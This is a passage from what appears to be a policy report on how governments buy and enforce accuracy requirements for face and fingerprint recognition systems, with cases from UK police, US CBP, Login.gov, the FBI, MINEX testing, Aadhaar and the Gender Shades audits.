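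The UK case is therefore mixed evidence that demographic tests influence purchasing. The Home Office presented the new algorithm as its response to the findings, and it paid for an independent test before using it. But it had commissioned the original test partly to inform future investment, and it would probably have replaced software from 2020 at some point anyway. The tests may have influenced what the Home Office checked before using the new product more than its decision to buy one.

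### Essex Police and a borrowed match threshold

Essex Police used live face recognition software from Corsight AI, an Israeli company. In an impact assessment, the force reported one false alert from more than 383,000 match attempts, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. This figure does not measure how many people on the watchlist walked past the cameras undetected, or compare results between demographic groups.

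To treat different groups equally, the force relied on a match threshold of "0.6 or above". The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this number came from the National Physical Laboratory's test of NEC's software. Nobody had tested the threshold on the different software the force was using. Each company scores similarity in its own way, so a score of 0.6 could be strict in one product and lax in another. The laboratory has warned that thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable.

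The force stopped using the cameras after August 26, 2025. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms that it paused after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks. It is uncertain whether the criticism of its assessment caused the pause. Still, this is one of the clearer cases in which concern about demographic performance changed how a force ran a system, because the force stopped using the system while looking for better evidence.

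That evidence came in March 2026 from two tests with very different results. The National Physical Laboratory found that Corsight's software detected 89 percent of the people on a watchlist. With a watchlist of 18,000 images, its false positive rate was 0.017 percent, or about 1 in 5,700. Researchers from the University of Cambridge used paid actors to test the working system. It detected only 50.7 percent of the people on the watchlist at the force's operational setting of 55, though false alerts were extremely rare.

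The laboratory reported its demographic results at the same match threshold of 55, so the threshold probably doesn't explain the gap between 89 and 50.7 percent. Cameras, lighting and the way people move may have made the system less accurate in use than in the laboratory. The system would have met a contract requirement of 85 percent detection on the laboratory's figure, but not on the 50.7 percent figure.

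The two tests also gave different results on its fairness. In the laboratory, the software detected 94 percent of Black men and 86 percent of white men, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The Cambridge researchers found that the working system was more likely to identify men than women, and Black participants than those from other ethnic groups. When a watchlist contains suspects, a higher detection rate for a group means that police stop more of the suspects they are looking for in that group. Whether they also stop more innocent people depends on the false positive rate.

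Other forces also had to work out their own approach. Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales used live face recognition by March 2026, according to a briefing from Parliament's science office, POST. In Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*, Scotland's biometrics commissioner, Brian Plastow, described police in England and Wales as "marking their own homework". Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the ICO audited five forces and made 107 recommendations. The forces accepted all of them at least in part. The ICO also told forces to check accuracy and reduce the risk of bias.

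The government now plans to replace some of this discretion with law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published in November, proposes an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Such a body might be able to stop police from returning to a setting with known differentials, which no purchase contract did in 2024. Immigration Enforcement, part of the Home Office, already has rules for live face recognition that include accuracy thresholds, McConvey (2026) reported in October in *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*.

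### Remote identity checks

Governments also use face verification to check identities online. For example, a person applying for a benefit may photograph an identity document and take a selfie, which the software compares. Unlike in a police search, the usual harm comes from misses, which are the main concern for honest applicants because a person the software wrongly rejects may lose access to a service.

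The US General Services Administration, which buys technology for other federal agencies and runs the Login.gov sign-in service, sponsored a study of five commercial products for remote identity verification. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification technologies across demographics* (Fatima et al., 2024) tested the products on 3,991 people and compared results by age, sex, race and skin tone. It found two products equitable across every group. Another wrongly rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others.

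One of the products that treated all demographic groups equitably still wrongly rejected about 10 percent of genuine users. An agency that required only equal error rates could therefore buy a product with a high error rate for every group. It would also need to limit the overall rate of wrongful rejection and offer people the software rejects another way to prove their identity.

Federal agencies use NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* when they set up online identity checks. The 2025 edition, SP 800-63-4, calls for independent testing of biometric algorithms, including their performance across demographic groups. This gives agencies a reason to ask for such results before they choose a provider, and providers that want federal customers a reason to pay for the tests.

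Digital identity providers in the UK do not yet test consistently across demographic groups. In October, *UK digital ID providers improve accessibility, but biometric alternatives lag* (McConvey, 2026) described a government report that found gaps in providers' demographic testing and in the alternatives they offered to biometric checks. Without demographic test results, a public agency cannot compare the products before it buys, and people whom the software wrongly rejects may be the first to discover how they differ.

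## What happens when a vendor or agency misses a requirement?

A government that buys an inaccurate system can withhold payment, demand repairs, end the contract, exclude the vendor from later competitions or sue for fraud. Public examples of a buyer doing any of these over an accuracy failure are rare. In one of the clearest, New York received fee credits from ShotSpotter when detection in Manhattan fell below 90 percent, but the city still renewed the contract. In other cases the buyer dropped the requirement, never checked whether the system met it, or kept paying.

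### From withheld payments to fraud suits

The mildest remedies are the repairs and price cuts that a buyer can demand before acceptance, and fee credits like New York's afterwards.

Ending the contract is more drastic. The federal government can terminate a commercial contract for cause if the vendor fails to perform, and the vendor may then owe damages. It can also terminate for its own convenience and pay for the work already done. An agency disappointed with a system has good reason to terminate for convenience or let the contract expire, because it then doesn't have to prove that the vendor failed. Outsiders see that the contract ended but may never learn whether accuracy was the reason.

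A vendor with a poor performance rating can lose future contracts. An agency can also debar a company, which excludes it from new contracts across the federal government, usually for up to three years. Officials generally reserve debarment for fraud, dishonesty or a serious record of failing to perform.

The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from a company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment. Whistleblowers can bring these suits and keep a share of the money. An honest failure to reach 98 percent is not fraud, because the company must have known that its claim was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The failure must also matter to the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that paying in full despite knowing about a violation is strong evidence that the requirement did not matter, so an agency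 that knowingly excuses a missed accuracy figure weakens any later fraud case.

### The missed photo target at US airports

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses face recognition to confirm that foreign visitors have left the country. At participating departure gates, an airline's camera photographs each traveler, and CBP's software compares the picture with stored photographs of the people booked on the flight. A CBP test team independent of the program checked the system in operation in May and June 2019, and GAO published the results in 2020.

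| Measure | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Travelers correctly matched | At least 90% | 98% |
| Travelers wrongly matched | At most 0.1% | 0.0092% |
| Travelers photographed | At least 97% | About 80% |

The system easily met both accuracy requirements, but those requirements covered only travelers whom the cameras had photographed. If the cameras photograph 80 of every 100 travelers and the software matches 98 percent of those, CBP confirms about 78 departures. Of the three requirements, only the photo target counted travelers the cameras missed.

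Cameras broke down at all three airports the testers visited, and staff had set up some gates incorrectly. Airline agents also skipped the cameras for families and people in wheelchairs to speed up boarding. On one of the five flights GAO's own staff watched, the software could not match about a quarter of the travelers, even after repeated attempts, because of poor cameras and lighting. CBP learned of this from GAO and then found the same problem on other flights at that airport.

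The test team recommended setting standards for the cameras so that they could photograph travelers of all heights, and investigating why they kept failing. CBP officials declined to take further action because they expected the rate to improve as airline staff and travelers got used to the cameras, and because they didn't want to dictate what equipment airlines bought. The airlines took part voluntarily, and CBP wanted to stay on good terms with them so that it could recruit more.

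The Department of Homeland Security's test director found that the system gave CBP officers at airports no clear, measurable benefit, which would normally have led him to rate it "not operationally effective". But it did make departure records more reliable, so he created a new category, "potential to be operationally effective". In December 2019 the department approved the system for full deployment.

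GAO recommended a plan to reach 97 percent, and the department agreed, but CBP removed the target instead. By June 2021 it had deleted the figure from a draft of the program's requirements. In July 2022 CBP officials confirmed to GAO that they were dropping it, and the department approved the revised requirements that November. GAO closed its recommendation as "not implemented".

CBP had a reasonable argument for dropping the target. It wrote the target in 2017, when it thought it might own and run the cameras itself. It later decided that it could not require airlines to photograph everyone, and it didn't have enough staff to supervise every gate. But it could have set a lower target or published each airline's rate. With no target, the program can meet its requirements no matter how many travelers board without being photographed.

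GAO's audit improved CBP's monitoring. In 2020, CBP had five analysts who reviewed two randomly chosen flights per airport each week, so bad lighting in one terminal could go unnoticed for weeks. Officials told GAO they had thought closer checks were unnecessary because match rates were high, but those rates covered only the photographs the cameras successfully took. By April 2021, CBP was producing automatic reports that alerted its staff and the airlines when performance fell below the required level.

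### Auditing the airlines

CBP bars its airline partners from keeping travelers' photographs or using them for their own business, and it has the right to audit the airlines. Airlines began using the system in 2017, but CBP didn't start its first airline audit until March 2020. By that May, it had audited one of its more than 20 airline partners and had no plan to audit the rest.

Officials told GAO that audits had not been a priority because the airlines could not access CBP's internal databases and had no incentive to keep the photographs. Airline representatives agreed that keeping the photographs would only create risk and liability. Privacy groups were less confident and suggested that an airline might, for example, use them to admit customers to its lounges.

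An employee of a CBP subcontractor broke CBP's rules by copying face images from a test at a land border crossing onto the company's network, and hackers stole data from that network in 2019. CBP found no sign that the images from the crossing were among the data posted online. CBP had never audited its contractors for privacy or security before the breach, but its officials doubted that an audit would have caught the copying, since the rules already prohibited it.

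CBP swiftly cut off the subcontractor's access and asked the main contractor to end the subcontract. CBP later made the subcontractor agree to improve its security, and had no plans to work with it again. CBP can evidently act quickly when it learns of a clear breach, but it is much easier to establish that an employee broke a rule than that an error rate is too high.

CBP audited more partners in later years. According to GAO, it reported one assessment in fiscal year 2020, assessments at five locations in 2021 and four more in 2022. It planned another four in 2023 and intended to start assessing seaports by 2024. At four a year, it would take at least five years to reach 20 airlines. The audits examine privacy and security rather than accuracy, so even after auditing every airline, CBP could not use the results to identify which airlines' cameras miss the most travelers.

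### Login.gov and the identity standard it did not meet

The General Services Administration (GSA) is both a federal agency and a vendor, because it sells its sign-in service, Login.gov, to other agencies. Some of these customers needed "identity assurance level 2", a NIST standard for linking an online user to a real person. To meet it, a provider must compare the user with the photo on an identity document, either physically or with a biometric check such as a selfie.

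In 2019, GSA's chief information officer stated that Login.gov could support level 2. In March 2023, GSA's inspector general reported that it did not, because the service had never included the comparison. According to GAO's *Identity Verification* (2024), Login.gov officials learned in 2020 that they could not offer level 2 but continued to charge for it, even after they told customers in February 2022. They billed level 2 customers more than $10 million through May 2022.

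This failure was much easier to detect than a high error rate. A customer agency could have opened an account and noticed that the online check didn't include a selfie step. The agencies seem to have relied on GSA's assurance, much as South Wales Police relied on its vendor's.

A private company that knowingly billed for a service it couldn't provide would risk a False Claims Act suit, but the consequences for GSA were internal. A GSA commissioner told Congress that none of the employees identified as having misled customers still worked there, according to Biometric Update's *GSA defends Login.gov fraud protections, still considering biometrics*. GSA also corrected its website and documents to state that Login.gov offered only the lower level, which doesn't require a provider to link users to a real identity.

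Most of Login.gov's customers kept using it. Of the 24 large agencies that GAO interviewed, 21 were using it to check identities, and 12 complained that it did not follow NIST's guidelines. Sixteen said it had improved their operations, which may explain why they tolerated the problem.

GSA took 19 months after the inspector general's report to meet the requirement. It added in-person checks at post offices and tested an online version with face matching. GSA (2024) announced in October that an independent assessor had certified both to level 2. GSA kept selling the older service alongside them, so customers still have to check that they are buying the right one.

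Login.gov kept its place in government despite the failure. In August 2026, an order from the White House budget director, *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (Vought, 2026), made it the standard way for the public to sign in to federal websites, with some exceptions. Agencies may still offer commercial alternatives, according to *White House mandates agencies use Login.gov for public-facing websites* (Robles, 2026). Login.gov had corrected the failure by then by adding a certified option. But agencies can no longer easily threaten to leave if the service falls short again.

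### How the FBI checked Idemia's work

In June 2018 the FBI gave Idemia, whose algorithm the UK Home Office later chose, an order worth up to $87.5 million over five years. Idemia, which had no competitors for the order, was to maintain and upgrade the software that matches faces, irises, fingerprints and palm prints in NGI. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Biometric Algorithm Purchase Order* (2022) examined how the FBI managed the order.

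The FBI had no quality assurance surveillance plan for monitoring the work. Officials seem to have thought the order too low-risk to need one, mainly because the price was fixed. The inspector general considered the fixed price a reason to monitor more closely. If an order doesn't state an acceptable level of quality, a vendor with a fixed fee can save money by delivering worse work.

The auditors did not measure the software's accuracy, which was outside the scope of their review. The FBI reported no significant problems with it, and the auditors came across none. The software may well have worked as it should, but without a surveillance plan, the lack of reported problems is weaker evidence of this.

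The FBI also made mistakes in its formal ratings of Idemia. It filed the first one 37 days late. In the second, the contracting officer entered "N/A" without explanation for a mandatory item, the company's compliance with regulations. A late or incomplete rating can hide a poor performer from other agencies or deprive a good one of credit.

Much of this came from poor planning. The previous contract was due to end in early May 2018, and the FBI took few substantive steps to replace it until the week before. It then used a simplified type of order intended for small purchases, generally those under $250,000. Such orders can omit several standard protections, including a clause on auditing the vendor's records.

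The FBI also left out a mandatory clause on whistleblower rights until March 2021. The people who maintain an algorithm are among the most likely to know if it is failing, and they may keep quiet if they don't know the law protects them. Idemia had its own system for reporting wrongdoing, which reduced this risk.

The contracting officer had never managed a contract larger than $750,000. The department of the FBI's chief information officer had the technical expertise to help design a monitoring plan but took no active part in the planning. One official there called the order a "smaller acquisition". In December 2020, 30 percent of the FBI's contracting positions were vacant.

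The FBI would have found it hard to punish Idemia even if it had discovered a failure. Its own system depended on Idemia, so a threat to terminate the contract would not have been very credible. An Idemia official told the auditors that no other company could maintain or upgrade the algorithm, because Idemia owned the code. The FBI feared that without maintenance NGI would become slow, vulnerable or even inoperable.

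The inspector general recommended that the FBI write surveillance plans for future biometric algorithm contracts. If the FBI writes one for the NGI purchase it is now preparing, it could state the accuracy it expects in regular use and also require a NIST result before award.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a thief took several watches from a shop in Detroit. City police sent a picture from the shop's security video to the Michigan State Police, whose face recognition system returned an old driver's license photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man from a Detroit suburb. A security contractor who had seen the theft only on video then picked Williams out of a photo lineup. Detroit police arrested him at his home in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. He was innocent, and prosecutors dropped the case.

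Michigan had bought the system from DataWorks Plus under a contract worth about $5.5 million. DataWorks combined algorithms from NEC and Rank One Computing. Its general manager told the New York Times in 2020 that the company tested algorithms by using poor-quality pictures to search for people it knew were in a database, but did not formally measure accuracy or bias. It is unclear what accuracy, if any, the contract required, and no such requirement seems to have played a part in what followed.

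Even a strict accuracy requirement might not have made this error a breach of contract. If the thief was not in the database, a requirement like Virginia's, which counts only misses, would not have counted the search. The State Police had also labeled the result an investigative lead that did not justify an arrest. Detroit's officers acted on it without solid independent evidence.

Williams sued the city, its police chief and a detective, but not DataWorks. In a June 2024 settlement, Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed to change its rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face recognition result, or on a witness picking the person from a lineup that followed directly from such a result. They must train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of color. The city also agreed to review cases since 2017 in which police had used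 face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

The settlement imposed stricter duties on the buyer than any purchase contract described so far, and it gave a court the power to enforce them. It did not require DataWorks to improve its software or Michigan to measure it. It also does not bind police elsewhere in the state, who could repeat Detroit's mistake with the same system.

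### Why so few buyers use their remedies

Agencies and vendors have little reason to publicize a dispute. Federal agencies share vendor ratings with one another but don't normally publish them, and a vendor may quietly repair a fault before the buyer accepts the system. Most of what is known about the CBP, FBI, Login.gov and ShotSpotter cases comes from auditors who could demand records. Buyers may therefore use their remedies, especially the milder ones, more often than the public cases suggest.

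The biggest obstacle to using harsher remedies is probably the agency's dependence on the vendor. The FBI needed Idemia to keep NGI running, New York's police feared that losing ShotSpotter would endanger the public, and CBP needed the airlines' goodwill. In each case, strictly enforcing the requirement would have hurt the buyer as well as its supplier. A smaller remedy, such as a fee credit, is a more credible threat because the agency can impose it and keep the system.

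A lack of staff makes failures harder to find. CBP had five analysts for 27 airports, and the FBI assigned a complex order to an officer with little experience of large contracts. An agency that cannot test a system cannot prove a breach, so withholding payment would be a legal risk.

Sometimes the vendor hasn't broken any term. CBP's matching software exceeded its accuracy requirements, and the missing photographs resulted from problems with cameras and boarding staff that the software company didn't control. The FBI never tested whether its limit on false positives was met, so it had no grounds to reject a system for exceeding it. UK police set their own match threshold, and Cognitec had no part in their decision to return to one with known bias.

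### A penalty from outside procurement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against deceptive advertising, can act against a vendor even if there is no purchase contract. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, a California company whose face recognition software is used in home security products, of making false claims. The company had said that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, was free of racial and gender bias, and had been trained on millions of faces.

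The FTC alleged that IntelliVision's training images showed only about 100,000 people, and that the company had created variants of those images. It also cited NIST's tests, in which IntelliVision's algorithms were not among the top 100 and had error rates that varied by demographic group. The published results gave the FTC independent evidence against the company's claims.

IntelliVision settled, and the FTC made the order final in January 2025. The company paid no fine. The order bars it from misrepresenting its software's accuracy or its performance across demographic groups, and requires reliable testing to support any claim about either. If the company breaks the order, it can face civil penalties.

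This remedy has some advantages over a contract. It covers IntelliVision's marketing to every customer, including households that could never negotiate an audit clause, and the FTC doesn't depend on the company's product. But the order regulates the company's claims, so IntelliVision could comply by advertising less and leaving the software unchanged. A government buyer can go further by copying a vendor's advertised accuracy into the contract, which makes a false figure a breach of contract as well as misleading advertising.

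## Have purchasing conditions made vendors' products more accurate?

Face recognition became many times more accurate while governments were choosing products by their NIST results, but the timing alone is poor evidence that government buying caused the improvement. Fingerprint software for the US federal identity card is a better test, because products had to meet fixed error limits and NIST published every pass and failure.

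### How far error rates fell

In 2018 NIST exactly repeated a 2013 test that searched for mugshots in a database of 1.6 million people. The best algorithm from October 2013 failed to rank the right person first in 4.1 percent of searches, and the best from June 2018 failed in 0.23 percent, according to Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*.

Later results come from a database of 12 million people, so the table gives June 2018 figures for both sizes.

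| Date | People in the database | Best miss rate (right person not ranked first) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | 1.6 million | 4.1% |
| June 2018 | 1.6 million | 0.23% |
| June 2018 | 12 million | 0.27% |
| Late 2018 | 12 million | 0.13% |
| Early 2021 | 12 million | about 0.1% |
| February 2023 | 12 million | 0.12% |

The late 2018 figure comes from NIST (2019), the 2021 figure from Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021), and the last from Biometric Update. In 2020 NIST removed unsuitable images, such as tattoos of faces, from its test set. NIST's corrected 2018 rates, used here for 12 million people, also exclude these images.

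Nearly all of the fall on this measure happened before 2019. Virginia passed its 98 percent requirement in 2022, Los Angeles County asked for NIST ranks in 2024, and the FBI announced its condition in 2026, so none of these can have caused it. Earlier buyers who used NIST's results to choose products might have contributed to it.

There has been little room for improvement on this measure since 2018, and later progress is easier to see on harder measures. With false positives limited to one in a thousand searches, the lowest miss rate NIST highlighted for 12 million people was 10.7 percent in June 2018. By early 2021, the two best algorithms had miss rates between 3 and 5 percent.

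The latest results continue the trend. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its newest algorithm made over 40 percent fewer errors than its 2025 entry in NIST's visa and border test. The announcement gives no error rates, so the rate could have fallen from 1 percent to 0.6 percent or from 0.1 percent to 0.06 percent.

### Neural networks, customers and rankings

Developers told NIST that the gains came from convolutional neural networks, and the timing supports this. Between 2010 and 2013, NEC reduced its misses by about 30 percent, and other active developers reduced theirs by around 10 percent. NIST was already testing face recognition in those years and governments were buying it, so neither testing nor government purchasing can by itself explain why progress sped up after 2013.

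The gains were also broad. By mid-2018, at least 28 developers had an algorithm that beat the best one from 2013. A new technique that any company could adopt explains this better than the influence of a few large contracts does.

Larger training sets probably helped too. Early research on these networks used photographs of roughly 10,000 people, and later work used roughly 10 million. Developers don't disclose their training images, so outsiders can't separate the effect of more photographs from that of better network design.

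Much of the demand came from outside government. Grother and colleagues note that most research on the new networks aimed to recognize faces in news and social media photographs. Microsoft's algorithm was the most accurate in their June 2018 mugshot searches, and the company had many commercial reasons to work on image recognition.

However, many agencies need to search a huge database with very few false positives, and the public benchmarks that researchers used did not test this. A company that wanted to check passport or license applications for duplicates also had to solve that problem. Government demand may therefore have influenced how companies applied neural networks, even though it did not produce the networks.

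Public rankings gave companies another reason to improve. Idemia's chief technology officer, Vincent Bouatou, said that companies learn from regular independent tests where to invest in research, according to Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE evaluations see strong showing from Idemia on mugshots*. NIST says its tests have "fostered improvements in the state of the art". Both have an interest in the tests' reputation, but the claim is plausible.

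Even companies far from the top of NIST's rankings pay attention to their position. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reported in January 2026 that an Entrust algorithm had climbed from 289th to 178th in one verification category. An algorithm ranked 178th would still fail a requirement like Los Angeles County's top 75, so Entrust probably had other reasons to improve it.

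Rankings have not made every product accurate. In 2018, error rates on the same test could range from a few tenths of a percent to over 50 percent. Rivers (2019) reported in *NIST Expecting Reduced Error Rates in Updated Face Recognition Vendor Test* that NIST's Mei Ngan described a "long tail" of developers who "just don't do that good of a job". A buyer who sets a minimum accuracy can refuse products that fall below it.

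### What evidence could separate the causes?

The best evidence would compare companies that depend on government contracts with similar companies that don't, before and after buyers introduced an accuracy requirement. NIST publishes the accuracy figures for such a comparison, but companies rarely disclose how much of their revenue depends on meeting a requirement. Their research plans and budgets would be even more useful but are usually private.

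Fingerprint searches offer a rough comparison. NIST tested software for searching large fingerprint databases in 2012 and not again until 2025. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale* reports Idemia's claim that its accuracy improved between five and ten times between the two tests. This suggests that a company can make large gains without a regular ranking for that task, although other NIST fingerprint tests continued during those years.

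Neurotechnology, a fingerprint and face recognition company, said that many tenders had relied on the 2012 evaluation to select technologies. A company that had improved since then got no credit for it in such a tender, so a purchasing condition based on an old test gives vendors little reason to improve.

Public test records can also contain signs of a requirement's influence. If vendors are working to meet a limit, some products that fail should come back in a better version, and some products should stop improving once they pass. Both happened with fingerprint software for the federal identity card.

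### The federal identity card

In 2004 President George W. Bush ordered a common identity standard for federal employees and contractors. This led to the Personal Identity Verification (PIV) card, whose components agencies had to buy from an approved list. The card holds fingerprint templates, which record the points where the ridges of a finger end or fork. Products from different companies must work together, because one company's software may have to read a template that another's created.

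NIST's Minutiae Interoperability Exchange (MINEX) test checks whether fingerprint software meets the program's requirements. A developer submits a generator, which turns fingerprint images into templates, and can also submit a matcher, which compares templates. For each submission, NIST creates about 2 million templates and makes about 3 million comparisons, according to NIST's *MINEX III*.

NIST's *MINEX III Compliance Guidelines* set two main error limits:

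| Test | Highest miss rate | Highest false match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two fingers, with other companies' compliant software | 1% | 1% |
| One finger, with the developer's own templates | 2% | 0.01% |

A matcher must meet both rates in the same row at the same time, so a developer cannot pass by loosening the match threshold. The one-finger limit came with MINEX III, which replaced an earlier test in 2015. NIST added the limit because it was closer to real use.

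MINEX III also rejects generators that place ridge points in a grid or another geometric pattern without a good reason. Software that fails any criterion is removed from the test pool. Approval normally lasts five years.

### How many products failed, and how many improved?

NIST's *MINEX Result Tables* list 266 submissions to MINEX III between August 2015 and July 2026, of which 118 passed and 148 failed. Seventy-one of the failures exceeded an error limit, 76 failed only because of where they placed ridge points, and one failed because its matcher produced too few distinct scores. The number with excessive error rates may be higher, because NIST doesn't test a matcher's accuracy if the generator submitted with it fails.

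Matchers from 18 developers exceeded the one-finger limit at least once. Eight of those developers later submitted a version that met it.

| Developer | First measured miss rate | Miss rate on passing | Full months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griaule | 4.28% | 1.97% | 13 |
| Beijing Hisign | 3.87% | 1.60% | 7 |
| Dermalog | 3.00% | 1.64% | 8 |
| Miaxis | 2.99% | 1.64% | 15 |
| Gemalto Cogent | 2.77% | 1.75% | 9 |
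| Hongda | 2.39% | 1.79% | 5 |
| EyeCool | 2.29% | 1.96% | 21 |
| Tech5 | 2.00% | 1.39% | 11 |

(Tech5's first result was just above the limit before rounding.)

Some of these companies might have improved anyway, but two of them stayed close to the limit for years. Griaule passed with a miss rate of 1.97 percent in October 2017. It next submitted a matcher in May 2022, when its five-year approval was about to expire, and that matcher's miss rate was 1.98 percent. EyeCool passed at 1.96 percent in 2019, failed with later versions at 2.07 and 2.08 percent, and passed again in 2025 at 1.96 percent.

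For these two companies the minimum seems to have become the target. Griaule did eventually go much further, reaching 0.64 percent in June 2026.

Idemia, one of the strongest companies, improved its matcher even though it gained nothing under MINEX by doing so. The matcher missed only 0.91 percent in 2016, when the company submitted it under its earlier name, Safran Identity & Security, and 0.18 percent by April 2026. The error limit may have helped to improve weaker products, but something else must have led the strongest companies to improve theirs.

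The rule on ridge points provides the clearest evidence that a requirement changed products. In March 2015 the Slovak company Innovatrics had software that met the older federal criteria, but its first two submissions to MINEX III failed that August and November because of how they placed ridge points. Innovatrics passed in June 2016. The French company id3 Technologies failed for the same reason in October 2015 and passed four months later.

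The new rule required these companies to remove a geometric pattern from their templates, and both complied within a year. They could have improved their neural networks or placed high in an accuracy ranking without making this change. NIST applied the same rule to its own fingerprint software, which failed in 2015 and again in 2019.

Other developers passed by leaving out the matcher. Startek, a Taiwanese company, lowered its matcher's miss rate from 6.53 percent to 2.95 percent over nine attempts between 2019 and 2023, but never met the limit. In August 2023 it submitted a generator alone and passed. A buyer who sees "MINEX compliant" on a brochure should therefore check whether the approval covers the matcher.

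The requirement also reached products that other customers can buy. In a letter to customers, Innovatrics stated that HID Global's V-Series and M-Series fingerprint devices use Innovatrics' compliant software. In this way, a condition of federal purchasing can become a de facto standard for a wider market. But HID uses a version adapted to its devices, so its customers have to trust that this version is as accurate as the one NIST tested.

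The error limits now exclude few new products. Only one of the 16 submissions in NIST's tables for 2026 failed on accuracy, while five failed on ridge points. Idemia's miss rate is about one eleventh of the one-finger limit. NIST could set a stricter limit for new purchases, but agencies would then have fewer suppliers.

### Three matching systems for Aadhaar

India's Aadhaar program has used competition between vendors instead of relying only on a fixed limit. Aadhaar gives residents a unique identity number, so its operator, the Unique Identification Authority of India, has to detect anyone who tries to enroll twice. The system compares each applicant's fingerprints and irises with those of everyone already enrolled.

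In 2010 the authority hired three groups of companies, led by Accenture, L-1 Identity Solutions and Mahindra Satyam, to run separate matching systems at the same time. It reportedly paid them for the checks they carried out and gave more work to the systems that performed better. A vendor could then lose income through poor accuracy without losing its contract, and the authority could move work to the other systems if one failed.

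In 2011 the French group Safran came to have an interest in two of the three systems, which made the competition less independent. It already owned Morpho, the biometrics company that partnered with Mahindra Satyam, and that year it also bought L-1.

The authority published error rates in *Role of Biometric Technology in Aadhaar Enrollment* (2012), when the database held 84 million people. In a test with 31,399 known duplicates, the system missed 11, or 0.035 percent. It wrongly flagged 0.057 percent of people who had not enrolled before. At that rate, staff would have to check about 570 false alarms for every million new people, and the number would tend to rise as the database grew.

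These error rates are very low, and the authority measured both kinds of error on a large working database, which the FBI had not done with its face search system. But the rates describe the whole system at one moment, and without results over time for each vendor, they can't show that the competition made any product more accurate. The system also compared up to ten fingerprints and two irises per person, so its error rates are a poor guide to what the same contract would achieve with faces.

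### Improvement without a contract

Companies can also improve a product because someone publishes its failures. *Gender Shades*, published in 2018, named Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, and reported the results of testing their software in 2017. The software guessed whether a photograph showed a man or a woman, which is a different task from identifying the person. The test used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries.

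Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Error rates were highest for women with darker skin.

| Company | In the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
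| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies from the first audit reduced these errors by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points in little more than a year, and their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points. No purchase contract required these improvements. In 2018, Amazon and Kairos had error rates similar to those of the audited companies a year earlier, which suggests that the rest of the market had not improved by the same amount.

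The comparison is limited because nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they might also have improved, from a worse starting point. The audited companies may also have had more money or better staff. Even so, their improvements were large and fast enough that the publicity probably contributed.

Purchasing conditions may not explain the improvements in face recognition, because NIST also publishes results under companies' names. A vendor that improves after a poor result may be protecting its reputation rather than a contract. In the identity card program, a vendor that failed faced both bad publicity and exclusion from federal sales, and the record is not enough to fully separate their effects.

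Publicity also has limits. After the first audit, IBM's product still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women, and customers could keep buying it. A contract that set a maximum error rate for each group would have given a buyer grounds to reject the product.

### Tuning to the test and staying out of it

A vendor can improve its score without making its product much better for users. The photographs in *Gender Shades* showed public figures, and researchers could obtain the set, so a company could have adjusted its software to those faces. Raji and Buolamwini's second test could not rule this out because it used the same photographs. A new set of faces would have been a stronger check.

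A developer may be able to tune its software to NIST's hidden images through repeated submissions if the images don't change. The MINEX images seem to have stayed the same for years. In January 2025 Gemalto Cogent submitted a matcher with exactly the same miss rates as its 2019 version.

EyeCool's final improvement in 2019, which took it from failing to passing, cut its miss rate from 2.01 to 1.96 percent, or five fewer misses in 10,000 attempts. No cardholder would notice that difference, and it might not hold up on other people's fingerprints. Griaule's long-term reduction from 4.28 to 0.64 percent is much too large to dismiss for these reasons.

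The face recognition gains also appear to be real. Accuracy rose on several types of photograph, and by late 2018 a few algorithms could match a side view to a frontal picture almost as well as the best algorithms of about 2010 had matched two frontal pictures. NIST gave developers technical feedback between test rounds in 2018, which may have helped some of them tune their software, but tuning to one set of mugshots would not produce the ability to match side views.

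Progress is harder to judge at companies that avoid the tests. Grother and colleagues wrote that a number of companies claiming to offer face recognition did not take part in 2018. Seven developers dropped out before the last round that year, and nine joined. Companies with weak products have more reason to stay away, so the published trend may make the market as a whole look better than it is.

Amazon was one of the companies that had not entered NIST's test, although US police were using its face recognition software. The FBI's planned requirement for a published NIST result would give such a company a reason to enter.

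### What the successful cases have in common

In both the identity card program and Aadhaar, someone other than the vendor measured misses and false matches together, whereas New York's ShotSpotter contract left out false alarms. Both programs also tested the task that mattered to the buyer, which for the identity card included reading templates made by a competitor's software.

Buyers could penalize a poor result when they had another vendor to turn to. Agencies could buy from another company on the approved list, and India could send more work to another matching system. The FBI had no such choice, because only Idemia could maintain the algorithm in NGI. The UK Home Office had alternatives when it used its own tests to choose Idemia, but such competition largely ends once the buyer signs the contract.

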